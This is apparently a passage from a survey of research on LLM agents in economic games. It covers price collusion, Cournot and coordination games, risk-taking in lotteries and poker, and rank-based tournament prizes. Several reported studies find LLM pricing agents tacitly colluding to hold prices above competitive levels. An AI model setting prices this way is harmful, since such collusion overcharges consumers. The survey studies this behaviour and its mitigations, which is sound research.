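(1/*N*)(1 + δ + δ² + ...) = 1 / (*N*(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth 1. A firm therefore keeps the agreed price only if 1 / (*N*(1 − δ)) is at least 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. A firm that cheats captures the whole market however many firms there are, but in a larger cartel it has a smaller share to lose.

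Firms whose patience exceeds the threshold can collude, but they won't necessarily do so. Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, so they still have to coordinate on a higher price. The calculation also assumes that rivals notice cheating immediately. Human experiments fit the general prediction that collusion is harder with more firms. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) found some collusion between pairs of firms and hardly any among four or five.

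### Two to five sellers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most research on pricing algorithms concerns markets with two firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, with experiments on markets of two, three, four and five sellers and ten runs for each number of sellers. Every seller was a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model.

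In each round, all sellers set their prices at the same time. Their cost was $1 per unit. Cheaper sellers attracted more customers, but not all of them, so even competing sellers could charge more than cost. Each agent's goal, given in its prompt, was to maximise long-run profit with a weight of 0.95 on the next period. The prompt also included the agent's own results and its rivals' prices from up to 100 past rounds, and the pricing plan the agent had written in the previous round. Agents didn't know the demand formula. They also couldn't send messages, whereas the vending-machine agents in other experiments could agree on prices in writing.

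Keppo and colleagues counted prices as converged when no two sellers' prices differed by more than 5 percent for 100 rounds in a row. If prices hadn't converged by round 1,000, they stopped the game.

| Sellers | Cartel threshold for δ | Rounds until prices converged | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Rise above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
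| 3 | 0.67 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.80 | Never within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Collusion took longer to appear as sellers were added, and groups of five never met the test for collusion. Keppo and colleagues see this as confirming that the classical prediction extends to language models. In their written reasons, agents in groups of three discussed matching their rivals at $2.00, while those in groups of five discussed the danger of being undercut.

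Keppo and colleagues reported prices 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent above $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. They used this benchmark for every group, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, so the comparison understates how far larger groups' prices exceeded the competitive level. The last two columns of the table instead use the competitive price that the same demand formula gives for each number of sellers. By that standard, five sellers still charged about 15 percent above the competitive price. Even this is a low estimate, because for groups that never converged, Keppo and colleagues recorded the lowest of the five prices in the final round.

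The five sellers, then, failed to agree on a common price, and the test for agreement gets harder as sellers are added. It requires every pair of sellers to keep their prices within 5 percent of each other, and five sellers form ten pairs, while two form only one. Convergence alone isn't evidence of collusion, because two agents told to care only about the current round also converged on the competitive price after 159 rounds.

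The cartel condition doesn't explain the failure either. Its thresholds are only a rough guide here, since undercutting didn't win the whole market. But a weight of 0.95 is far above all of them and would be enough for twenty firms in the textbook case, so the agents had enough reason to collude if they could settle on a price. The three-seller groups did this almost perfectly, since $2.00 is also the price that maximises their joint profit. It is a round number too, which may have made it easier to stop there.

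### What else breaks up collusion

Keppo and colleagues also varied the type of seller in two-seller markets, and some of these changes reduced the price rise as much as adding competitors did. The rise fell from 22 to 10 percent when a patient agent faced one that cared only about the current round, and to 7 percent when only one agent could see its rival's past prices.

Mixing types of algorithm also prevented convergence. One opponent was a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error how much each price tends to earn. Prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level against a Q-learner that had finished learning, and 8 percent above it against one that was still learning. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one weakened collusion only slightly. Prices still rose by 21 percent, though convergence took 458 rounds, and the smaller model gradually began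 to follow the larger one's price.

A check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the $1.92 that would have maximised their joint profit. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, they charged $1.04, barely more than cost. The instruction changed prices much more than adding three sellers did in the DeepSeek markets, although Keppo and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-mini in larger groups.

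In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a third seller that set its prices at random pushed the prices of two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents below the competitive level for that market. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B agents raised their prices when the third seller was another copy of the same model. The models and prompts differ, but a random seller also can't be rewarded for keeping its price up or deterred from cutting it, so the other two have less reason to avoid cutting theirs.

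### A different result for three sellers

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) used the same demand formula and found that a third seller weakened collusion. The collusion score is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the highest possible joint profit, with both benchmarks recalculated for each market size. From two sellers to three, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.98 to 0.36, GPT-5's from 0.56 to 0.27 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.19. Of the five smaller open models tested at both sizes, Mistral 7B scored slightly above zero, while the other four priced so low that they earned less than competitive profits in both markets.

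Even with the right benchmark, Lee and Park's results conflict with those of Keppo and colleagues, whose three-seller groups reached the best joint price. Several differences in design may explain this. Lee and Park averaged profits over all 300 rounds, including those when agents were still searching for a price. Their agents also saw only the previous round's prices and their own cumulative profit, whereas Keppo and colleagues' agents saw up to 100 past rounds and their own earlier plan. An agent with little history may find it harder to tell a cheating rival from one that is experimenting.

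The model also matters. Qwen-2.5 32B cut prices and earned less than competitive profits in Lee and Park's markets, while a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it colluded in Keppo and colleagues' study. The further training may explain the difference, but so could the different prompts.

Lee and Park's scores varied greatly between runs. For example, with three sellers and a prompt that stressed long-run profit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.41 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69. All four models with positive scores at two sellers had lower scores at three, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

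### Choosing quantities instead of prices

In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on their total output. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a simple version with agents running on Gemini Pro. A firm that produces *x* units earns *x*(15 − *X*), where *X* is the total output of all firms.

With two firms, each firm's best response is to subtract its rival's output from 15 and produce half the result. In equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 by raising its own output to 5.625.

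The agents began at the equilibrium, but one cut its output to 4 in the second round and to 3.75 in the third. Its rival followed, and by round five both were producing 3.75. When Yao and colleagues forced the rival to produce 5.625, the agent raised its own output to 5, and it returned to 3.75 after the rival cut back to 2.5. In a test of end-of-game behaviour, the agent began to produce more in round nine and played its best response in the last round. The agents were therefore responding to their rival and to the end of the game, rather than cooperating out of habit.

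The results depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff reached the equilibrium. Yao and colleagues also tested a resource-allocation game, in which each agent's share of a fixed resource is proportional to its bid. The agents again approached the best joint outcome, but Yao and colleagues had explained in the prompt that everyone would gain from lower bids, and had advised the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid and punish any agent that took advantage. The result therefore shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan, but doesn't show whether they would have thought of one themselves.

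In larger groups, agents still learned to cooperate when they could see each player's action, but their play became erratic when they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues consider this irrational, because rivals affect a firm's profit only through their total output. They suggest that the agents take fairness into account and so try to compare themselves with others.

A simpler explanation may be that the agents that saw only totals also weren't told how many opponents they had. A firm can work out its best response from the total, but its share of the cooperative output is 15/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of firms. That is 3.75 with two firms and 1.5 with five, so an agent that doesn't know *N* can't know how much to produce to cooperate. It also can't tell whether a high total comes from one firm cheating or from every firm slightly overproducing. To separate these explanations, an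 experiment would have to reveal the number of players but not their individual actions.

Five firms can collude in a quantity game. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents chose both production and investment, and prices averaged 12 to 32 percent above the equilibrium across three experiments. The larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more and profited from the high price. Keppo and colleagues found that five sellers failed to collude in their markets, but those sellers' prices were 15 percent above the competitive price for five, which is within the same range. Much of the apparent conflict between the two results comes from the benchmark and from the requirement that prices converge.

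### Coordination without temptation

In all these games, an agent may defect because it gains by doing so. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game without that motive. Each player privately picks a number, and the whole group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns either whether the sum was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. Players can't communicate, and a game ends after fifteen rounds.

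When players learn exactly how far their sum is from the target, they can overcorrect by an amount that grows with the size of the group. Suppose three players learn that their sum is 30 too low. They hit the target if each adds 10, but overshoot by 60 if each adds the full 30. Ten players who each added 30 would overshoot by 270. To avoid this, players need to correct only their own share of the error, or let some members adjust while others stay put.

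Maini and colleagues repeated an earlier human experiment with four language models. They matched its targets and its 18 sessions, which had between two and 17 players. The table gives the average number of rounds needed to solve a game, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The models in these rows reasoned step by step before answering.

| Group and feedback | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
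|---|---|---|---|
| People, exact error | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, exact error | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.3, exact error | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| People, too high or too low | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, too high or too low | 6.7 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.3, too high or too low | 7.2 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

People and models both needed more rounds in larger groups, even though nobody could gain by defecting. Worse performance in larger groups therefore doesn't prove that agents have become more selfish. DeepSeek-V3.1 was faster than people at every group size when told only "too high" or "too low". People gained much more from learning the exact error, while Llama 3.3 did worse with it.

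On average, human groups corrected about 77 percent of the error in each round and model groups about 139 percent, so the models tended to overshoot the target. In games with exact feedback, 4 percent of people in small groups and 19 percent in large groups kept the same number throughout, which left fewer people making adjustments in the large groups. No model ever kept the same number for a whole game. People also got faster over successive games, while the models mostly did not.

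Only four sessions had ten or more players, so the results for large groups are rough. The models are also much less capable than current ones, and a newer model might easily divide the error by the number of players.

### Hundreds of agents

Most experiments stop at about ten players, and those on an AI development race at five. Studies of much larger groups tend to simplify the agents' task. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and García examined whether agents that repeatedly see one another's opinions come to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) sets out their result in a formula. If *m* is the margin by which one opinion leads, from −1 to 1, an agent adopts that opinion with probability

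½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When the margin is small, the next margin is about β times the current one, so a slight majority grows only if β is above 1. Suppose 55 percent of agents hold an opinion, a margin of 0.1. In the next step, the majority grows to about 57 percent if β is 1.5 and shrinks to 54 percent if β is 0.8.

In this formula, group size matters only if it changes β. For many models, β falls as the list of opinions in the prompt gets longer, and beyond a certain size the group no longer reaches consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes this limit to agents becoming worse at noticing a narrow majority in a long list. N therefore has its effect through the length of the prompt, while incentives stay the same. Models that score higher on a general knowledge test tend to reach consensus in larger groups. *Opinion dynamics* (2025),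 a review of the field, reports that recent models can coordinate in groups well above 150 to 250, the usual size of informal human groups.

The size of a population is also distinct from the number of players in one game. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma in a large network and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. Overall cooperation could look human, but individual agents varied less than people did and responded differently to others' cooperation. Human-like average cooperation in a large group is therefore weak evidence that individual agents behave like people.

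In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of long prompts by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy and turn it into code. The resulting programs played twenty-round games in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256, and received only the number of players who had cooperated in each earlier round. The researchers asked for a selfish strategy in half the prompts and for one that served the group in the other half.

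Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. They scored the outcome from 0 percent, the lowest possible total payoff, to 100 percent, the highest. When groups grew from 4 to 64 players, the score fell from 65 to 4 percent in a public goods game, from 91 to 15 percent in a game about a shared resource, and from 57 to 23 percent in a game where everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. Selfish strategies dominated all three games with 64 players.

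Part of the reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators. These groups earn more than others and attract imitators. If half the users cooperate, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only cooperators, but a group of 64 almost never does.

The fall in cooperation in the public goods game is weak evidence about the effect of group size itself, because Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2, so the return on a contributed unit dropped from 0.5 to 0.03 as the group grew. In the threshold game, each player's benefit from success was the same at both sizes, but one player's contribution was less likely to decide the result in the larger group.

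Group size affected the three models differently. In the shared-resource game, groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's cooperative strategies did well at every size. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, even when all of them were selfish, but with 64 players even its cooperative strategies reached only 50 percent of the possible score. All three models played by the same rules, so the difference comes from the strategies they wrote.

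## Measuring risk-taking in play

To study how group size or prizes affect risk-taking, researchers need to know why an agent took a risk. The agent may tend to choose gambles with widely spread outcomes, it may have misjudged the odds, or the reward scheme may make the gamble its best move.

### One bet, three explanations

Suppose an agent can keep 40 chips or stake them on a bet that has a 30 percent chance of paying 100 chips and otherwise pays nothing. The bet is worth 30 chips on average, and the agent takes it.

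Suppose an agent gives up a certain 40 chips for a 30 percent chance at 100, with nothing if it loses. The bet returns 30 chips on average, so an agent that knows the odds and values every chip equally takes it only if it likes risk. An agent that mistakenly puts the chance of winning at 50 percent expects an average of 50 chips, so it may bet without liking risk. If the game rewards only players who finish with 100 chips, keeping 40 is useless and even a very cautious agent should bet. Prizes for finishing first often create this situation.

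A researcher can't tell from the bet alone which explanation is right, but can find out by changing one thing at a time. If the agent keeps its 40 chips once the prompt states the odds, it had misjudged the odds. If it keeps them once every chip earns the same amount of money, it was responding to the prize. If it still bets after both changes, it probably has a taste for risk. The researcher can then raise the sure payment until the agent stops betting, to find its certainty equivalent, the sure payment it values as much as the bet. Here, a certainty equivalent above 30 chips indicates a taste for risk, and one below 30 indicates an aversion to it.

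One ambiguity remains even then. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that someone who turns down a small chance of a very large sum may dislike risk or may have little use for so much money.

### Bets with stated odds

Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent, or the sure amount a model valued equally with the gamble, rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but 9.49 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens. Older models came closer to neutral when they saw all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, so some of their apparent caution was probably a failure to calculate.

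Both models were also more risk-averse at higher stakes, which a test at low stakes alone would not have shown. Claude Opus 5 valued an even-odds gamble about 5 percent below its average payoff when that average was $10, and about 15 percent below when it was $10 million. Over the same range, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to valuing the gamble about 8 percent below its average payoff.

Ordinary poker is much harder to interpret, because a player's bets depend on guesses about the other players' cards and habits. *Skewness Preferences* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider, 2024) avoids this problem by studying an insurance offer on a poker website. When two players have no decisions left and only the remaining cards can settle the hand, the site shows each player's chance of winning and offers each a sure payment worth 99 percent of their average payoff. In about 4.5 million such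 choices, people took the sure payment 20.0 percent of the time when they were likely to win and 14.2 percent of the time when they were likely to lose. Their attitude to risk therefore depended on the shape of the gamble, which a single score for caution would hide.

### Six models at a poker table

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) inferred attitudes to risk from whole games of no-limit Texas Hold'em. In this form of poker, each player gets two private cards. Before anyone acts, two players must post bets called the small blind and the big blind. Players then take turns to fold, call (match the current bet) or raise. Three shared cards follow, then a fourth and a fifth, with more betting at each stage. "No-limit" means that players may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. A player wins by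 having the best hand at the end or by getting everyone else to fold.

Rong and colleagues ran thirty poker sessions of 100 hands in self-play for each of six models, and another thirty with all six models at one table. Each table had six seats, every player started with 1,000 chips, and the blinds were 5 and 10. The prompt described only the current hand, so agents couldn't learn how their rivals tended to play. It instructed them to consider their position, the pot and everyone's chips, but gave no goal, such as winning as many chips as possible. The published hand records indicate that the program restored every stack after each hand. In one run, a player lost 410 chips and began the next hand with 1,000.

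Rong and colleagues used two main measures. Participation is the share of hands in which an agent voluntarily puts in chips before the first shared cards are dealt, so posting a blind doesn't count. Proactiveness is the share of hands in which it raises before then. Raising counts toward both measures, but calling a bet counts only toward participation.

In self-play, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18 to 23 percent of hands and raised in about 6 to 15 percent. GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent and raised in about 21 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model.

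At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 entered hands and raised significantly more often than in self-play, and Gemini did both significantly less often. The other four models showed no significant change. Rong and colleagues liken this to social polarisation, but the agents may have faced different bets. GPT-5.4's rivals at the mixed table raised less than its copies did in self-play, so it could often enter a hand for a smaller bet. Gemini's rivals raised more than its copies did, so it more often had to match a larger bet or fold.

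| Model | Hands won, self-play | Hands won, mixed play | Average chips gained per win, self-play | Average chips gained per win, mixed play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 8.1% | 28 | 163 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 17.0% | 12.1% | 25 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.9% | 12.9% | 62 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.8% | 19.2% | 205 | 168 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 18.7% | 165 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 30.8% | 413 | 130 |

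In self-play, every model wins about one hand in six regardless of style, because six copies share the wins equally. But the size of the wins differed with style. Copies of GPT-5.4 often stayed in against one another and built large pots, while copies of Gemini mostly folded and played for small ones. In mixed play, GPT-5.4 won almost four times as many hands as Gemini, but its average win was less than a third of its self-play average.

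### Higher blinds and shorter stacks

Rong and colleagues then tested whether the models adjusted to changes in the stakes. In one set of self-play games, each player still had 1,000 chips, but the big blind rose from 10 to 50, 100 and 200. The table shows the average change in percentage points at each step.

| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |
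| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |

Claude, MiMo and DeepSeek cut back most overall. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed.

Rong and colleagues treat higher blinds as greater risk, but raising the blinds also changes which moves are profitable. With a big blind of 10, a player can call for 10 chips and later win up to 990 more from one opponent. With a big blind of 200, a call takes 200 chips and leaves at most 800 more to win, so weak cards that occasionally turn into a strong hand are worth less. But the two blinds together rise from 15 chips to 300, which gives players more reason to compete for them. A good player who cared only about average winnings would therefore also play differently. The results show that five models responded to the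 blinds, but not that they became more risk-averse.

In the other set of games, one player had 500 or 100 chips while five copies of the same model kept 1,000, with ten runs per condition. Most models played more carefully with the short stack. MiMo had the largest drop in hands entered, Claude and DeepSeek had clear drops, and Qwen had a small one. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less when it had 100 chips, and Gemini again hardly changed.

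People often do the opposite when they are losing. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, found that experienced online players became more aggressive when they were behind in a session. But the short-stacked models had no losses to win back, because they started with fewer chips and their prompts contained no earlier hands. They also had little reason to save chips for later if the program restored their stacks after every hand, although this wasn't in the prompt.

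The smaller stack may also have affected the other players. In one hand record, a player with 1,000 chips saw an "effective stack" of 100, apparently because the program reported the smallest stack still in the hand. Some of the short-stacked player's caution could therefore be a response to changes in its opponents' play.

### Hands won and chips won

Winning 31 percent of hands doesn't show that GPT-5.4's style was profitable. A player who bets all 1,000 chips on every hand against rivals who call only with excellent cards wins most hands, but usually gains only the 15 chips in blinds. The player needs about 67 such wins to make up for losing one full stack.

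Multiplying the number of wins by the average gain suggests that GPT-5.4 gained about 4,000 chips from its wins in every hundred mixed hands, compared with about 1,300 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 would still have lost chips overall if it lost an average of more than 58 in its other 69 hands, and Gemini if it lost an average of more than about 14 in its other 92. Rong and colleagues don't report these losses, so it isn't clear which style earned more.

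*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), a similar experiment that did count chips, put seven models through fifty tournaments of twenty hands. GPT-5.4 again entered the most hands, 32.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the fewest, 14.8 percent. The two models' styles therefore persisted in quite a different setup, where agents could take notes on their opponents. GPT-5.4 won 18.0 percent of hands, more than an even share of 14.3 percent, but lost 1,060 chips overall. Gemini won only 9.7 percent of hands and lost 2,095 chips. Claude Opus 4.6 won 19.4 percent, barely more than GPT-5.4, but gained 15,730 chips.

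The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini could easily be due to luck. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) estimated that skill outweighs chance in human online poker only after about 1,500 hands, and *Poker Arena* had 1,000.

### Appetite for risk or weak poker?

Entering many hands can be a mistake rather than a preference for risk. Potter van Loon and colleagues used the share of hands a player stays out of as a sign of skill, and found that players with a higher share tended to earn more in the following six months. A share one standard deviation higher predicted about two extra big blinds per hundred hands. They note that poor players often grow impatient for action or overestimate how profitable their cards are. Gemini's low participation could therefore reflect better judgement rather than more caution, although a player can also fold too much.

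Language models make mistakes at poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against a program whose strategy is close to equilibrium, and adjusted the scores for luck. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a loss of 0.178 big blinds per hand for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.75 for folding every hand. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair.

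Li and colleagues argue that models know the principles of poker but often apply the wrong one. When they gave models advice written by expert players and restricted them to reasonable moves, the losses of GPT-5.5 and two Claude models fell by 49 to 61 percent. Misjudgement could therefore plausibly explain some of the risky play at Rong and colleagues' tables. Their result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 entered too many hands there, because good players enter far more hands against one opponent than against five.

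In one hand published by Rong and colleagues, three players had folded and only the two blinds were left to act when GPT-5.4 raised to 30 with a seven and a five of different suits. The raise fits all three explanations: GPT-5.4 may have favoured risk, overrated two weak cards, or correctly estimated that both blinds would fold often enough to make the raise profitable. One blind folded at once, and the other called but folded to the next bet.

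Raising isn't always the riskier choice, either. In another hand, Qwen raised to 30 with an ace and a ten, everyone folded, and it collected the blinds before any shared cards appeared. A call would have left more of the outcome to chance. Under the proactiveness measure, this raise counts as risk-taking, just as a raise that leads to a 2,000-chip pot does.

OpenAI's models showed little general appetite for risk in the lotteries. GPT-5.1 was slightly risk-averse, GPT-5.6 was neutral, and GPT-5.4 fell between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a relative of the most cautious poker player, was also neutral when it played for tokens. Models from families at opposite ends of the poker ranking made similar choices when the odds were stated, which suggests that their poker styles differ for some other reason. This evidence is indirect because the lotteries and poker games used different model versions, and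 Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery answers may not predict what agents do in more realistic settings.

### What the game logs could settle

Rong and colleagues published their complete logs, including the prompts that show each player's private cards. Anyone could use them to calculate each model's net winnings over the 3,000 mixed hands and how much its results varied from hand to hand. They could also check whether GPT-5.4 gained or lost chips when it entered with weak cards, and what other models did with similar cards in the same position and with the same amount to call. If its extra entries lost chips on average, they were probably not a correct response to the rewards.

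That would still leave a taste for risk and a misjudgement of the odds as possible explanations. The agents were prompted for a move without commentary, so the logs contain few clues to how likely an agent thought it was to win. In a new experiment, researchers could use a separate call to ask agents for their estimated chance of winning, or offer them a sure payment with the odds displayed, as the poker website did. The researchers would also need to state what the agent is playing for. Chips had no fixed value in Rong and colleagues' games, and no prize depended on who finished ahead.

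## Payoffs that depend on rank

A prize for finishing first can make gambling sensible even for a player who doesn't like risk, and it can make helping another player a mistake. But experiments on "competition" between language models often vary something other than the prize. They may show agents their rank, or test whether agents pursue a high rank for its own sake.

Suppose three agents finish a game with 70, 60 and 50 points. If the payoff depends on rank, the agent with 70 gets a prize, and would get the same prize with 61. An experimenter can show agents their ranks without paying them for rank, by listing the three scores in every prompt and paying a dollar per point. An agent cares about rank for its own sake if it gives up points to get ahead when its pay depends only on points.

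A strategic player should respond to a new prize rule because the rule can change which move is best. A player rewarded only for points has no reason to change its play when it sees a leaderboard, unless it can learn something useful from the scores, such as which strategies are working. If it gives up points to overtake a rival, it either values winning in itself or has made a mistake.

### Prizes, effort and luck

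Tournament theory goes back to *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979), a working paper that became a journal article in 1981. Lazear and Rosen asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, although the person's skills can't have tripled in a day. In their account, the president's salary is a prize that need not match what the president produces, because it also motivates everyone who hopes to get the job.

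In their basic model, two workers compete for a winner's prize *W*₁ and a smaller loser's prize *W*₂. Each worker's output is *μ* + *ε*, where *μ* is the skill or effort the worker puts in, at a cost of *C*(*μ*), and *ε* is luck. The higher output wins, and the margin doesn't matter. A worker who wins with probability *P* expects

*P* *W*₁ + (1 − *P*) *W*₂ − *C*(*μ*).

The worker adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For two identical workers, this happens when

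(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0) = *C*′(*μ*).

Here *C*′(*μ*) is the cost of one more unit of effort, and *g*(0) is how much that unit raises the chance of winning. If the unit adds 5 percentage points and the prizes are $1,000 apart, it is worth $50. If luck matters so much that the unit adds only 1 point, it is worth $10.

Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes. Raising both prizes by $1,000 makes the contest more attractive to enter but gives nobody a reason to try harder. The more luck matters, the larger the gap has to be to produce the same effort.

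Lazear and Rosen left aside the case in which workers can also choose how much luck is involved. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) found that this case has a single equilibrium, with excessive risk and little effort. The formula suggests this happens because extra effort hardly changes the chance of winning when results depend mostly on luck, so both players can work less and still win half the time. Hvide proposed giving the top prize to the player with the most moderate output, which can restore high effort and low risk.

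Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) later reached a more optimistic conclusion about effort in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. They also let contestants choose their risks, and found that a winner-take-all prize produces more effort than any other division of the same budget. In most games for language models, however, agents pick from a list of moves and face no penalty for trying harder, so only the part of the theory about risk carries over.

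### When a gamble is worth taking

Suppose each player chooses between a safe move that scores 50 and a gamble that scores 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The gamble averages 40 points, so a risk-neutral player rewarded for each point should play safe, regardless of the number of rivals.

Now suppose only first place pays, and tied players split the prize. With two players, safe is still the better move:

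- Against a safe rival, playing safe ties and earns half the prize. Gambling wins 0.4 of the time.
- Against a gambling rival, playing safe wins 0.6 of the time. Gambling earns 0.5 on average, because the two players are in the same position.

Safe is better in both cases, so it is dominant. A third player changes this:

- If both rivals play safe, playing safe earns a third of the prize, or 0.33. Gambling earns 0.4.
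- If one rival plays safe and the other gambles, playing safe earns half the prize when the gamble fails, which is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Gambling earns 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.32, since a successful gambler takes the whole prize if the other gamble fails and half if it succeeds.
- If both rivals gamble, playing safe wins when both fail, which is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Gambling earns 0.33.

The game has an equilibrium in which two players gamble and one plays safe, and another in which each player gambles with probability 5/7. It is not an equilibrium for all three to play safe or for all three to gamble, because any one of them would gain by switching.

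With four players, gambling is dominant when only first place wins a prize. In the right half of the table below, every player except the last gets an equal prize. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, treat a contest as more competitive when it divides its budget more unequally, so winner-take-all is the most competitive rule a contest can have and the equal-prize rule is the least.

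| Three rivals | Only first pays: safe | Only first pays: gamble | All but last paid: safe | All but last paid: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Two safe, one gambling | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| One safe, two gambling | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| All gambling | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The numbers are average prizes. In the top row, four safe players tie. If only first place pays, each gets a quarter of the prize, while a lone gambler wins it 40 percent of the time. If everyone but the last is paid, the four share three prizes and get 0.75 each, while a lone gambler finishes last 60 percent of the time and so averages 0.4. The other rows are calculated the same way. With two gambling rivals, a gambler competing for first place has a 0.4 chance of success and shares the prize with any rivals that also succeed, so it earns 0.4 × (0.36 + 0.48/2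 + 0.16/3) = 0.26.

Changing only the prize rule therefore changes whether all four players should gamble or play safe. When they all gamble, each still wins a quarter of the time, but the average score falls from 50 to 40.

The number of players matters because a lone gambler wins 40 percent of the time against any number of safe rivals, while an equal share of the prize shrinks as the group grows. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) studies this more generally by modelling a population whose members meet in random groups. Only the winner in each group has offspring, and the offspring copy the winner's choice. In small groups, such contests can fail to favour risk-takers, contrary to the usual conjecture.

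Their examples for pairs use three options that each average 1 point. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1.5 two times in three and otherwise nothing, so it beats the first two times in three. The third pays 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25, so it loses to the first two times in three. The second and third are both riskier than the first, but only the second usually beats it. The third also beats the second five times in nine, so each option usually loses to one of the others.

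The conjecture holds in large groups, because only a very high score is likely to win. Selection then favours the option most likely to produce the highest scores, even if its average is poor. The result is weaker when the whole population plays in one contest instead of many separate groups.

### Ahead or behind

A player's position partway through a contest can also change the best move. Suppose two players each have one move left, and one leads by 30 points. Both have the same two options, a safe move and a gamble. If the leader plays safe, the trailing player loses by playing safe but wins 40 percent of the time by gambling.

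But the leader can gamble too. If both gamble, the trailing player wins only when its gamble succeeds and the leader's fails, which happens 24 percent of the time. If the trailing player plays safe while the leader gambles, it wins 60 percent of the time. The leader does best by matching the trailing player's choice, while the trailing player does best by choosing differently, so in equilibrium both choose at random. The trailing player gambles about 79 percent of the time and the leader about 53 percent.

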